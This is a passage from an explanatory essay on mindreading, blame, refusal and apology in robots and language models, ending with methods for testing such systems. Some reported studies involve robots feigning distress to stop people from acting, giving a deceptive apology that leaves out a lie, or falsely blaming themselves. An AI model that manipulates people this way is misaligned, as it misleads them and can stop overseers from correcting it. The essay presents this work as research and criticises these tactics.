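*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), by the same team, reports that the router isn't specific to beliefs. The team tested three models, each with about three billion parameters, on sentences such as "In the painting, the cup is green", "Yesterday the flower was blue" and "If things were different, the flower would be white". A part of the activations that controlled one kind of sentence also controlled the others. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is full control,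 the average transfer was 0.73 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon3. The researchers had decided in advance to count 0.7 or higher as a shared mechanism. Qwen2.5 and Falcon3 only just passed, and each fell below 0.7 in at least one of its three runs.

If this is right, these models handle what Anna believes much as they handle what a painting shows. Autistic children in Leslie and Thaiss's experiments did well on photographs and badly on beliefs, which suggests that people use something extra for beliefs. Polyscheme is closer to the language models, since it represents minds and imaginary situations with the same kind of world. But unlike a painting, a person acts on what they believe and can be blamed for getting it wrong. A mechanism that keeps "green in the painting" separate from "blue in reality" is only part of what a model needs to attribute a belief. The model also has to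 connect the belief to what the person wants and does. Steele and colleagues say that their belief experiments don't test whether models make this connection.

In the second paper, the researchers gave the models a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5, one part of the activations controlled which colour the model reported but had no effect on who received the object. A different part controlled who received it and changed the reported colour only 32 per cent of the time. The two parts were less separate in Falcon3, and Pythia couldn't apply the rule.

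This experiment involved a single colour with no conflicting belief, so it doesn't show that the same split occurs when a model reasons about people, but it makes the possibility worth checking. For example, a robot might correctly report that the operator thinks the tower is hers, without using that belief to decide whether to blame her.

The two papers are preprints that rely on a small set of sentence templates, mostly about colours. Scale also seems to matter, since seven-billion-parameter models could reliably work out beliefs from what a character saw and three-billion-parameter models couldn't. These interventions require access to a model's internal numbers, which companies usually keep private for their strongest systems. Steele and colleagues could therefore test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 only by asking them questions.

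### Adding an explicit belief tracker

Instead of relying on hidden activations, a designer can store beliefs in a separate structure and use the language model to interpret the text. According to the first of Steele and colleagues' papers, Sclar and colleagues did this in 2023 by maintaining a graph of each character's beliefs, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs, while the model generated its answer. Sclar and colleagues argued that larger models alone wouldn't acquire the ability to track beliefs, because it is inherently symbolic. Steele and colleagues have preliminary evidence that some models already handle nested beliefs, such as "Anna thinks Ben thinks", by reusing the ordinary value slot with a new router.

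Cuzzolin surveys several other designs. One of them, Decompose-ToM, divides a question about someone's mind into four simpler tasks. If somebody asked the soda-can robot whom the operator takes to be the owner of the red tower after the secret sale, the tasks might go like this:

1. Identify whose mind the question is about, which is the operator's.
2. Reframe the question from her point of view as "Who owns the red tower?"
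3. Go through the events and update a description of the world.
4. Check which events she could know about, and leave out the sale.

The language model can then answer a simple factual question by saying that the operator owns the tower. EnigmaToM similarly uses a neural knowledge base to record the state of each person and object, and masks information to reconstruct what a character could know.

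Other designs add probabilities. The method introduced with MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people's activities at home, combines language models with the inverse planning that Baker and colleagues used for the food trucks. In the soda-can room, such a system could describe what the operator has seen and done, list possible combinations of her beliefs and desires, and use a language model to estimate how likely her latest action would be under each. An ordinary program could then apply Bayes' rule. The designer would no longer have to invent the probability that an honest operator apologises, but would have to check whether the language model's estimates were accurate.

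Wang and colleagues instead left the beliefs inside the network. Their system uses a small probe to detect whether a question is about the facts or someone's belief, then strengthens the attention heads that handle that kind of question.

An explicit tracker makes mistakes easier to find. If a robot accuses the operator because its tracker lists her as knowing about the sale, its designer can look up when the tracker added that belief to her record. But the tracker can't correct the language model's misreadings. If the model misses a line in which her partner tells her about the sale, every later step will treat her as unaware of it.

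### Authority and address

These experiments on language models mostly concern what someone believes about a drink, a colour or a place. ToMnet also infers what an agent prefers. A moral agent has to represent more, including what the other person intends, what she thinks others owe her, and whether she has the authority to demand it.

Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, give one reason why research might concentrate on a few of these. They organise the field with a list of seven kinds of mental state from developmental psychology: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts and non-literal communication. Most of the tests they reviewed focus on beliefs and intentions. The list omits obligation and authority, which is reasonable in one way because neither is a mental state. But a person's belief about her authority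 is a mental state, and a researcher who follows the list could easily treat it as one more belief about a fact. Cuzzolin mentions a system called TOMA, in which social norms and roles trigger the system to group individual beliefs into broader concepts. But using a norm to organise beliefs is different from representing who may hold whom to that norm.

Researchers could adapt the methods that work for beliefs. They might write three versions of a story about the red tower:

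- The owner has given the operator the tower.
- He hasn't, but she sincerely believes that he has.
- He hasn't, and she knows it, but everyone in the laboratory does what she says.

A probe for her real authority should respond only to the first version, and a probe for the authority she believes she has should respond to the first two. If a probe for authority responds to the third, it is probably detecting who gets obeyed, which is all a network such as ToMnet would need to predict behaviour. Researchers could then copy the activations for real authority from the first version into the second. The model should then accept her order without changing its answer about what she believes. Researchers would also have to vary the wording, in case the probe had only learned to detect the word "given".

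Even that experiment would use a story in which the model is not a character. Zhu and colleagues used third-person stories, and Prakash and colleagues asked about Bob and Carla. In their review, Ma and colleagues found only three tests that treated the model as a participant that perceives, communicates and acts. When the owner tells the robot "You knocked down my tower on purpose", the robot has to recognise that he is addressing it, that he is complaining, and that he has a belief about its intentions. Researchers could look for these representations by comparing the model's activations for that sentence with its activations for a report that Robot 7 had knocked down somebody's tower on purpose, then testing whether the differences affect how the model replies.

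A designer who has no such evidence about a particular model should keep the record of claims outside the network. The language model can propose an entry when the operator says the owner gave her the tower, and a separate check can hold back the entry until the owner confirms it.

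## Using attributed mental states to blame, excuse and reply

Once a robot has worked out what someone believed and whose claim she ignored, it has to decide how much to blame her and what to say. Knowing that she made a mistake isn't enough to decide either, because people sometimes blame one another for mistakes. Psychologists have measured how people combine what an agent believed with what happened when judging that agent, and designers can compare a robot's judgements with these results.

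### Sugar and poison

Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, studied how an agent's beliefs and an action's consequences each contribute to moral judgement. Young and Waytz (2013), in *Mind attribution is for morality*, describe a typical story from this research. Grace is touring a chemical factory with a co-worker and stops to pour coffee. She spoons powder from a container into her co-worker's cup. The story has four versions, because the powder can be sugar or poison and Grace can believe it is either. In the accident version, she trusts a label that wrongly reads "sugar", and her co-worker dies. In the failed attempt version, the label wrongly reads "toxic", so she thinks she is poisoning her co-worker, who drinks the coffee and is fine.

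*Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* reports average ratings from a later experiment with the same design, in which 27 people judged how permissible each act was. Higher ratings mean more permissible.

| | Nobody is harmed | Somebody is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent means no harm | 5.86 | 3.48 |
| The agent means harm | 2.32 | 1.29 |

Participants judged the failed attempt more harshly than the accident, although only the accident hurt anyone. Young and Waytz say that people almost universally judge this way. A harmful outcome still lowered the rating, by 2.38 points when the agent meant no harm and by 1.03 points when she did, perhaps because acts meant to harm were already rated so low.

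How much the outcome matters also depends on what people are asked to judge. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes an experiment by Fiery Cushman about Jenny, who is welding in a sculpture class. Versions of the story differed in whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she thought she would, and whether she did. The burn had almost no effect on how wrong people thought her action was, but it increased how much they blamed her. According to Young and Waytz, judgements about punishment depend on outcomes more than judgements about character or permissibility do. A robot that used a single score for how bad an action was would therefore combine judgements that people make separately.

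People blame Grace more when her false belief leads to a death than when it does no harm. Young and Waytz think that people are still judging her mind, since participants rate the same belief as less reasonable when somebody dies and blame her for holding an unreasonable belief. But Grace had the same label in front of her in both cases, so blaming her more for bad luck may seem unfair. A robot that learned to blame from human ratings could also judge her belief by its outcome, and in effect tell her that she should have known better.

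### Knowing the belief and using it

Recognising a false belief and taking it into account when assigning blame are different skills. Young and Waytz report that five-year-olds, who usually pass the false-belief test, judge someone who causes harm through a false belief about as harshly as someone who causes it on purpose. Children don't fully excuse accidents until they are about seven. Adults with a diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome who pass standard false-belief tests also judge accidents especially harshly.

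Brain research supports the same conclusion. *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Young, Camprodon and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment that used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt a brain area that is active when people think about mental states. Participants then relied less on what the agent had believed, and judged failed attempts to do harm more leniently. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex judged failed attempts as more permissible than accidents, the reverse of the usual order. Young and Waytz suggest that these patients can represent a harmful intention but have no emotional response to it.

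A robot could likewise represent a belief without using it. One subsystem might correctly record that Grace thought the powder was sugar, while the blame module uses only information about who was harmed.

The experiments make the robot's task look easier than it is, because the stories usually state what the agent believes. Even then, readers can misunderstand. In one experiment in *Means to an end*, 26 per cent of participants who read about the failed attempt with the coffee got a question about Grace's intention wrong, though nobody who read about the accident did. The 26 per cent excludes people who had already misread the outcome.

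How much an innocent intention excuses an act also depends on the kind of norm violated. *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains* discusses four experiments in which Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe found that innocent intentions excuse violations of purity, such as sexual taboos, less than they excuse harm. A robot that reduced blame for ignorance equally for every wrong would sometimes surprise the people around it, although it is debatable whether people are right to make this distinction.

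### The path model of blame

The ratings show which facts people use, but not how they get from one to the next. Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, say that blame takes account of what the agent caused, whether she acted intentionally, her other mental states, and what she should and could have done differently. Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe had already arranged these considerations in an order, which they called the path model of blame. It works roughly as follows:

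1. Has something happened that violates a norm? If not, there is nothing to blame anyone for.
2. Did an agent cause it? If a storm did, blame stops here.
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally? If so, go to question 4. If not, skip to question 5.
4. What were the agent's reasons? Good reasons reduce the blame and bad ones increase it.
5. Should the agent have prevented it? If she had no such obligation, she is not to blame.
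6. Could she have prevented it? The more easily she could have, the more she is to blame.

In Grace's accident, her co-worker died because Grace put poison in the cup. She put the powder there intentionally, but she believed it was sugar, so she did not intentionally poison anyone. The robot therefore moves to question 5. Anyone who makes a drink for someone else should take some care over what goes into it, especially in a chemical factory. But the label read "sugar" and nothing suggested that it was wrong. Grace could have prevented the death only by testing the powder, so she deserves little blame, if any.

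Suppose a guide had warned the visitors that morning that somebody had mixed up the labels. The answers to questions 1 to 5 stay the same, but Grace is more to blame because she could have avoided the death by asking the guide about the powder. The robot should also go back to question 2 and consider whoever mislabelled the container, since more than one person can contribute to a death.

In some accidents, blame depends instead on what the person was obliged to do. *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms* includes a story about Matilda, who walks past a neighbour's swimming pool as a child is about to dive into the shallow end. A label on the pool has led her to think it is the deep end, so she says nothing, and the child breaks his neck. A passer-by has less of a duty to check the depth than a lifeguard, so the same belief would be a much weaker excuse if Matilda were the lifeguard.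 The subsystem can supply her belief, but her role has to come from somewhere else, such as the record of claims.

An example from Malle and Scheutz shows that a small amount of information may decide question 3. Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, and about 75 per cent of people judge that she did it intentionally. If they read that she was homeless and needed a shirt, they have a reason why she would steal it. If they read that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, it looks like an accident. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a program could start by picking out phrases such as "needed a shirt" and "forgot". That might work for a story with a reliable narrator, but a shoplifter can falsely claim that she forgot.

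Question 4 is about the reasons the agent acted on, which may differ from the reasons available to her. Young and Waytz describe an experiment by Robert Woolfolk, John Doris and John Darley about a man named Bill, whose wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers tell Bill to shoot Frank, or they will shoot both men and the other passengers. In one version, Bill has forgiven Frank and obeys in horror. In the other, he is glad of the chance to kill Frank. Participants held Bill more responsible when he wanted to kill Frank, although the threat was the same in both versions. A robot that recorded only the threat would treat the two cases alike.

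There is evidence that people follow this order. When Guglielmo and Malle let participants ask for information about a bad event, the participants tended to ask about causes first, then intention, and then reasons or preventability, even under time pressure. A robot can also use the order to choose its next question and to connect each plea to the judgement it is meant to change. "I was pushed" answers question 2, "I didn't mean to" answers question 3, "I had to" answers question 4, and "I couldn't have known" answers question 6.

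Question 6 in the model covers only whether the agent could have prevented one event, so a robot needs a separate check for exemptions. The model's path also ends in an amount of blame and does not cover who may express it, to whom, or whether the injured person has already forgiven the agent.

### Inferring intention from the alternatives

In the stories, the experimenter says what Grace intended. A robot usually has to infer it, and one clue is what else the person could have done. In 2015, Max Kleiman-Weiner, Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues built a model of this inference, noting that earlier models could infer beliefs and desires from behaviour but did not represent intentions. Their model represents a decision as a diagram linking the available actions to their effects and to how much the agent values those effects. It infers those values from the choice, then compares what happened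 with what the agent would have chosen if things had been different. They used it to explain people's judgements about intention and permissibility in familiar and new trolley problems.

Suppose Nadia is watering her garden while her neighbour Tom's shirts hang just over the hedge. A narrow spray would keep them dry, while a wide spray would soak them but save her ten minutes. She knows the shirts are there and chooses the wide spray. The ten minutes are worth 1 unit to her, and soaking the shirts is worth −4 if she minds, 0 if she doesn't care and 2 if she wants to annoy Tom. The robot uses the noisy-rational rule with β set to 1, and all the numbers are illustrative.

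| | She minds soaking them | She doesn't care | She wants to soak them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Advantage of the wide spray | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| Probability of choosing it | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Probability after she chooses it | 8% | 64% | 28% |

The robot should probably think her careless, not spiteful. But suppose the wide spray took effort worth 1 unit instead of saving her time. The probability that she wants to soak the shirts would then rise to 46 per cent. Her action and its effect on Tom are the same in both cases, but the inference changes because she has passed up an easier alternative that would have kept the shirts dry.

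An agent can want something to happen without acting in order to bring it about. One way to find the intended effects is to look for the smallest set of effects that explains the choice. A set explains the choice if the agent would have no reason to prefer her action were those effects going to happen anyway. If Nadia doesn't care about the shirts, she would have no reason to choose the wide spray if both sprays saved ten minutes. The time saved is therefore enough to explain her choice, and soaking the shirts was a side effect. If she wants to annoy Tom, she would still have a reason to choose the wide spray even if both saved ten minutes. The set then has to include the wet shirts, which means she intended to soak them.

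The calculation assumes that Nadia knew about the shirts. If she thought the line was empty, her choice of the wide spray is not evidence of her attitude to Tom. The robot also needs to know what alternatives she thought she had, since a narrow setting she has never discovered is not an option for her.

### Bello and Bringsjord's model

These models assume that it is clear who caused what, but people's judgements about causation are less orderly. *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self*, Knobe and Nichols's chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Free Will*, reports experiments in which a bee lands next to John, a man who is afraid of bees. Either he pulls his hand away or his hand trembles. Some participants rated whether John caused his hand to move. Others read that the movement knocked over a glass of milk, and rated whether John caused the milk to spill. Both groups used a scale from 1 ("disagree")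 to 7 ("agree").

| | John caused his hand to move | John caused the milk to spill |
|---|---|---|
| He pulls his hand away | 6.10 | 4.95 |
| His hand trembles | 3.95 | 5.48 |

When John's hand trembled, people were more willing to say that he caused the spill than that he caused the movement that led to it. The contrast was sharper in a story where a nerve disease makes his arm twitch and knock a glass to the floor, with average ratings of 2.0 for "John caused his arm to twitch" and 4.8 for "John caused the loud noise".

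Knobe and Nichols think that people change their idea of what counts as John. When they "zoom in" on one movement, they picture him as an executive who stands apart from his fears and nerves and decides what to do about them. When they "zoom out" to take in the glass and the noise, they see his fears and nerves as part of him. In another experiment, John's hand trembled when he thought about asking for a promotion. People tended to disagree that John caused the trembling but agreed that his thoughts did, which supports the claim about zooming in. Knobe and Nichols accept that somebody might instead explain the results by a complicated concept of causation.

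Bello and Bringsjord (2013), in *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, built a computational model of intuitions about the self and causal responsibility. They started from Bello's earlier Polyscheme model of mindreading and added constraints from construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, space or social relation, or that are unlikely to happen. They hypothesise that much of the variation in people's answers comes from how mindreading interacts with the way the mind organises concepts.

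The two parts could work together like this. An observer close to the scene simulates John in detail, and from John's point of view the fear happens to him. An observer further away represents John with a broad concept such as "the man who spilled the milk", which doesn't represent the fear separately. John then seems to have caused the spill but not the tremble. Bello and Bringsjord describe their results as initial.

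Bello and Bringsjord use the model to support a wider argument about method. A moral machine needs concepts such as free will, personhood and responsibility, but philosophers have not agreed on any of them. Bello and Bringsjord don't expect agreement soon. They also see no hope of building a machine that always does the right thing according to some general theory and can explain itself in terms its human partners would understand. They therefore recommend studying the concepts that ordinary people use and how those concepts depend on the architecture of the mind.

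The argument for copying human judgement is strongest for conversation, because an excuse works only if the listener recognises the distinction it relies on. A robot that counted every movement as the person's own doing could not recognise "my hand slipped" as an excuse. The argument is weaker as a guide to what anyone deserves, because human intuitions include mistakes. Knobe and Nichols asked people to imagine a universe in which earlier events completely cause every decision. Only 14 per cent said that a person there could be fully morally responsible. When others read about a man in that universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and children, 72 per cent said that he was fully morally responsible. At least some people seem to be responding to the vividness of the story rather than the question of principle, and a robot that faithfully copied human judgement would do the same.

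Even the distance effect is hard to copy, because psychologists disagree about its direction. Tal Eyal and colleagues found that people judge both good and bad acts more extremely when the acts are distant. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, found in four experiments that thinking more abstractly made people less outraged by wrongs and less impressed by virtue. Plaks and Robinson (2015), in *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, add that intention has parts. An actor may have the wider goal in mind without focusing on the act, or the other way round. Someone who accidentally runs over a rival while driving to his house to poison him has only the wider goal in mind. A model with a single "intention" value could not represent this case properly.

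Bello and Bringsjord could reply that removing bias requires first settling what the right answer is, which is the problem they were trying to avoid. But some checks don't require a complete moral theory. If the robot blames John for the noise but not for the twitch that made it, the designer can have it reconcile those judgments before it accuses him. It would be sensible to use the human model to predict how people will react, and to apply stricter rules to the robot's own verdicts.

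### Moral competence as a set of skills

Predicting and judging are only part of what people expect of someone they hold to account. Malle and Scheutz divide moral competence into five elements:

- a system of norms
- a vocabulary for talking about norms, violations and responses to them
- moral cognition and affect, which include detecting violations and judging blame
- moral decision making and action
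- moral communication, such as criticising, justifying, excusing and apologising

They suggest that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if they see that it has norms and at least one of the other elements. A robot can therefore be partly competent. A security monitor might detect violations well but be unfit to make decisions, and a robot that judges correctly may be unable to explain its judgments.

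Norms are harder to build than the soda-can robot's single rule suggests. Malle and Scheutz say that people activate different norms in an office and a bathroom, or with a boss and a friend, and update them by watching what others expect and punish. Norms also form a hierarchy, from values such as respect down to rules such as not eating with your fingers, and their order of importance changes with context. A mindreading subsystem needs this network of norms to identify which norm applied before it can infer whether someone knew she was breaking it.

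Malle and Scheutz find no compelling evidence that moral judgement requires emotions, and argue that an agent who spares others pain through careful thought is still acting morally. But a robot that remarks flatly that a man deserves a significant amount of blame for hitting a child in the face may upset its listener. People expect criticism to match the severity of the offence, and can see too little concern as a moral defect in the speaker. The robot may therefore need to adjust the force of its words even if it feels nothing, though designers should be wary of making it feign anger.

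A robot also needs competence to respond to blame. Malle and Scheutz see blame as a way of teaching, since it gives the person who broke a norm reasons not to do it again. Blaming a robot would not serve this purpose if the robot could not take the criticism into account in later choices. Designers therefore need to ensure that when a robot accepts a complaint, it changes how it acts rather than only apologizing.

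### When a robot should refuse

The most developed work on robots' moral speech concerns refusing instructions. In 2015 Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed that before a robot carries out an instruction it should check a series of conditions, based on what speakers normally take for granted when they ask someone to do something:

1. **Knowledge.** Do I know how to do it?
2. **Capacity.** Am I physically able to do it?
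3. **Priority and timing.** Can I do it now, given my other goals?
4. **Social role and obligation.** Does my relationship to this speaker oblige me to do it?
5. **Permissibility.** Would doing it violate any norm?

If a condition fails, the robot can refuse and say which condition failed. In one demonstration, a small humanoid robot on a table refused to walk forward because there was nothing to support it beyond the edge. When the human promised to catch it, it walked forward. In another, it refused to walk into an obstacle, and then refused to switch off its obstacle detection because the speaker was not authorised to give that order.

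Giving a reason is useful because the other person can then respond to it. If the robot only says "no", she has to guess whether it is broken, busy or objecting. The promise to catch the robot was a good answer to an objection about falling, but it would not have answered an objection that she lacked authority. The robot already does some second-person reasoning, since condition 4 depends on who is speaking and what that person is entitled to require.

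However, the conditions require little mindreading, because they concern the robot, the action and the speaker's role but not the speaker's beliefs. The robot on the table had to trust the promise, much as GI-2 accepted the operator's story about who owned the tower. A robot that also modelled the speaker could check whether she was standing close enough to catch it and whether she had kept her earlier promises.

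The order of the checks can also mislead the listener. Suppose someone tells a robot with no arms to throw a colleague's laptop out of a window. If the robot checks its abilities first and stops at the first condition that fails, it will say that it can't throw things. The person may reasonably conclude that it has no other objection. A better design would keep checking and report the moral objection first when there is one.

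### From objection to revised judgement

Robots will also have to speak to people who have already done something wrong. Briggs quotes Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who warn that some people will fail to meet their obligations and that robots must deal smoothly with what follows. The example of the wet shirts is small enough that we can trace the whole exchange.

Suppose Tom has asked a garden robot to look after his laundry, and it sees Nadia's wide spray reach the shirts. On the earlier figures, it is 64 per cent confident that she doesn't care about them. Speaking for Tom, it tells her that the water is reaching his shirts and asks her to stop, without saying that she is doing it on purpose. This informs her if she hadn't noticed, and the request applies even if she had.

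Nadia turns off the water and says that she thought Tom had taken the washing in. To understand this as an excuse, the robot has to represent that Nadia thinks the robot believes she knew the shirts were still out. If it treated her words only as a statement about laundry, it might correct her by saying that the shirts were still out, which she has just found out.

Her answer also exposes a gap in the robot's reasoning, because its table assumed that she knew the shirts were there. Suppose the robot now gives a prior of 0.2 to the possibility that she thought the line was empty, and reduces the other priors in proportion. The wide spray would then have seemed harmless to her, so she would choose it with probability 0.73. Given that she did choose it, the probability of this explanation rises to 0.35. If she would give this excuse with probability 0.9 when it was true and 0.2 when it wasn't,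 hearing it raises the probability to 0.71. The robot can also check whether the hedge hides the line from where she was standing and whether Tom carried in a basket at noon. If both are true, the excuse is even more likely to be true.

If the robot accepts her excuse, she may still be partly to blame, so the robot moves from question 4 to question 5 in the path model and asks whether she should have taken care. People who spray water over a boundary probably should, and she could have looked over the hedge. The robot can withdraw any suggestion that she soaked the shirts knowingly, and tell her that it would help to look first next time. It should not tell her that the matter is closed, because Tom may want her to wash the shirts again, and forgiving her is up to him.

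The robot should respond differently to other replies. If she says "They'll dry", she admits that she knew and offers a poor reason. If she says "The line was on fire", she also admits that she soaked them intentionally, but she offers a justification, a claim that the act was right in the circumstances. The robot should then check for scorch marks and perhaps thank her. If she says that the robot has no business telling her what to do, she is challenging its authority to speak, so it should reply that Tom asked it to speak, not give a longer account of the damage.

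### How people receive refusals, blame and apologies

People respond to robots as if such exchanges mattered, at least for a while. In an experiment that Peter Kahn and colleagues published in 2012, a humanoid robot wrongly told students that they had not done well enough in a game to win a 20-dollar prize. Afterwards, 65 per cent of the students held the robot morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a person, but more than they would a vending machine. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so the result is evidence of what people attribute to a robot that talks well, but provides little evidence of what the robot could do by itself.

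People may also hold robots to different standards. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues found in 2015 that people expected a robot more than a human to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed it more if it did not. A robot that predicted reactions to its own decisions from reactions to human ones would be wrong in such cases. People's ideas about how robots work may contribute to the difference. Knobe and Nichols told participants about a computer whose entire program directed it not to move its robotic hand, and about a man whose every thought and desire was against moving his. Participants rated the possibility that each would cause its hand to move anyway on a seven-point scale, with averages of 2.48 for the computer and 4.85 for the man. "My program made me do it" may therefore sound more like an excuse from a robot than "my desires made me do it" does from a person.

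A robot's refusal can change what people do. Briggs and Scheutz asked participants to order a small robot to knock down towers of coloured cans, including one that the robot had built itself and appeared proud of. When the robot obeyed without protest, everyone had it knock that tower down. When it protested and acted distressed, many participants gave up. This influence is encouraging if a robot has a good reason to object, but here the robot was only simulating distress. The same display could stop people from damaging somebody's property, but it could just as easily stop them from correcting a robot's mistake.

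Ryan Blake Jackson, Ruchen Wen and Tom Williams argued in 2019 that a robot's refusal should be as blunt as the wrong is serious. In their experiment, people liked robots that misjudged this less, and found them too polite, too direct or too harsh. Jackson and Williams also found that a robot's clarifying questions can weaken people's sense that an act is forbidden. If someone gives a robot an immoral order and it asks which of two people she means, it seems willing to obey. A robot should therefore check whether an order is permissible before it asks for details. Asking what the speaker believes, such as whether she realises whose property is involved, does not suggest that willingness.

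Blaming people is riskier for a robot than refusing them. In an experiment published in 2010, Victoria Groom and colleagues had participants teach a robot their preferences. The robot performed badly, then blamed the participant, the team or itself. People reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them and preferred the one that blamed itself. A robot that always blamed itself would be pleasant to work with, but it would leave the person's mistakes uncorrected and would often say something false.

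Studies of apology show a similar conflict between what works and what is honest. Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner tested a robot that led people along a poor route and then had to guide them in a simulated emergency. Apologizing right after the error did little to make people follow the robot again, but apologizing when they had to decide whether to follow it did much more. An apology meant only to gain compliance could therefore work better if delayed, although the people whose time the robot had wasted were owed one immediately.

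In a 2023 experiment by Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Howard, participants drove a friend to hospital in a simulation, and a robot assistant falsely warned them of police ahead. When they learned that there had been no police, the robot gave one of several responses. None fully restored their trust, but the most effective was a plain apology that didn't mention lying. The researchers suggest that people tend to assume a robot's false statements are mistakes, and an apology that leaves out the lie doesn't correct that assumption. A robot that apologised this way would be exploiting an accurate model of what its listener believed. To acknowledge the wrong, it would have to correct that belief and accept that the listener might trust it less.

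## How to test the subsystem

When the garden robot tells Nadia that she couldn't have known about the shirts, it may have worked out what she believed, or it may say this to everyone because people like to hear it. A tester can't tell which from a single conversation, but can find out by giving the robot pairs of cases that differ only in what the other person knew or meant, and checking whether its answers change as they should.

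### The four stages

The test has four stages: attributing a mental state to a person, predicting what she will do, judging what she did, and replying to her. All four can use the same pair of cases. Suppose a colleague telephones the operator in the soda-can room about the red tower. In the knowing version, he correctly tells her that the owner wants to keep it. In the mistaken version, he has misheard the owner and tells her she can have it. In both versions, she then orders the robot to knock the tower down.

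| Stage | Question or task for the system | Knowing version | Mistaken version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Whose tower does she think it is? | The owner's | Her own |
| Predict | If the owner comes in, will she thank him for the tower? | No | Probably |
| Judge | Is she to blame for giving the order? | Yes | No, or much less |
| Reply | Answer her order | Refuse, and object that he wants to keep it | Refuse, and tell her that her colleague got it wrong |

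The robot should refuse in both versions, because the owner's claim doesn't depend on what she believes. A tester who checked only whether it refused would therefore learn nothing about its mindreading.

Other pairs should vary what she intended but keep what she knows the same. For instance, she might know in both versions that the tower belongs to someone else and that the robot will hit it. In one version she wants the tower knocked down, and in the other she only wants the robot to reach the far wall. To test excuses, pairs should vary what the other party thinks about the robot. After the robot knocks the tower down by mistake, the owner might complain in one version that it did so on purpose, and in the other that it didn't check. The robot should reply "I took it for the green one" only to the first complaint.

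At the first two stages, the tester should count a pair as correct only if the system gets both versions right. Otherwise a system that always answered "the owner's" would score 50 per cent. At the third stage, the tester can compare how often the system blames her in each version. To test the replies, the tester can show people both stories and both replies and ask them to match each reply to its story. If they do no better than chance, her belief has made no useful difference to what the robot says.

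Each stage also needs a fresh conversation, because a system that has just stated what she believes can reuse that answer when it predicts, judges or replies.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the tester runs 100 pairs, and the system blames the person in 80 of the knowing cases and 75 of the mistaken ones. The difference is 5 percentage points. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two proportions and *n* is the number of cases of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

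√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.75 × 0.25/100) ≈ 0.059.

The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times this, or about 12 points, so the data are compatible with a true difference from about −7 to 17 points. Because that range includes zero, the result doesn't show whether belief affects the system's judgement. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the tester would need about 530 cases of each kind.

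This calculation treats the 200 cases as unrelated, although they come in pairs. Comparing the verdicts within each pair can be more sensitive, but the result is still weak. At best, the system blamed only the knowing person in five pairs and never blamed only the mistaken one. Even if belief had no effect, all five differences would go the same way one time in 16.

If a system blamed the operator in 80 knowing cases and only 20 mistaken ones, the gap would be 60 points, with a margin of error of about 11. Something in the mistaken version would clearly be affecting its judgement, but it might just be the word "misheard". The tester can check this by making the operator wrong about something irrelevant, such as the number of cans in the tower, which shouldn't reduce the blame. The tester can also include cases where the operator could easily have discovered her mistake, so the blame should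 fall by less. The pairs should also vary whether she saw, heard or inferred what she believes, so that no simple rule about wording fits them all.

Test cases in which nobody comes to harm are also useful. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* reports that these adolescents judged accidental harm less permissible than a comparison group did, but that the two groups didn't differ significantly in their judgments of harmless acts. The second result makes it less likely that the adolescents simply judged everything more harshly.

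The layout of a question can also affect a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when the options "Case 1" and "Case 2" were relabelled "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that some earlier claims about models' moral judgements don't hold up. A tester should therefore repeat each case with different labels and the options in a different order.

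### Early tests of language models

Most early tests stopped at the first two stages. Michal Kosinski started the debate in 2023 by reporting that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic false-belief tests without any training for them. Models might have memorised the classic stories, so he had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new ones. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 passed about as many of the new tests as six-year-old children do.

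Tomer Ullman replied by making small changes to the tasks. In one familiar story, someone finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. He gave many examples in which GPT-3.5 passed the original task but didn't recognise that the change removed the false belief. The opaque and transparent bags are a matched pair, and a test that used only the opaque one would have missed the failure.

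In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave people and language models a wider battery of tests, covering false beliefs, indirect requests, irony and faux pas. Cuzzolin notes that LLaMA2 outperformed people only on faux pas. That success is hard to interpret without similar stories in which the speaker knows the remark will hurt. Someone who commits a faux pas doesn't realise this, so a model that always answered "she didn't know" would seem very perceptive.

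*SimpleToM* (2024) compared the first three stages directly. Each of its two-sentence stories comes with questions about what a character is aware of, what she will do, and how to judge her behaviour. For example, a story might describe a shopper who picks up a sealed carton of sour milk. She can't tell that the milk is sour, so she will probably buy it, and that would be reasonable. Models generally scored near 100 per cent on awareness but often much lower on the other two questions. The best model on judgement, DeepSeek-R1, got only 65.8 per cent right.

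### Reruns and new tests in 2026

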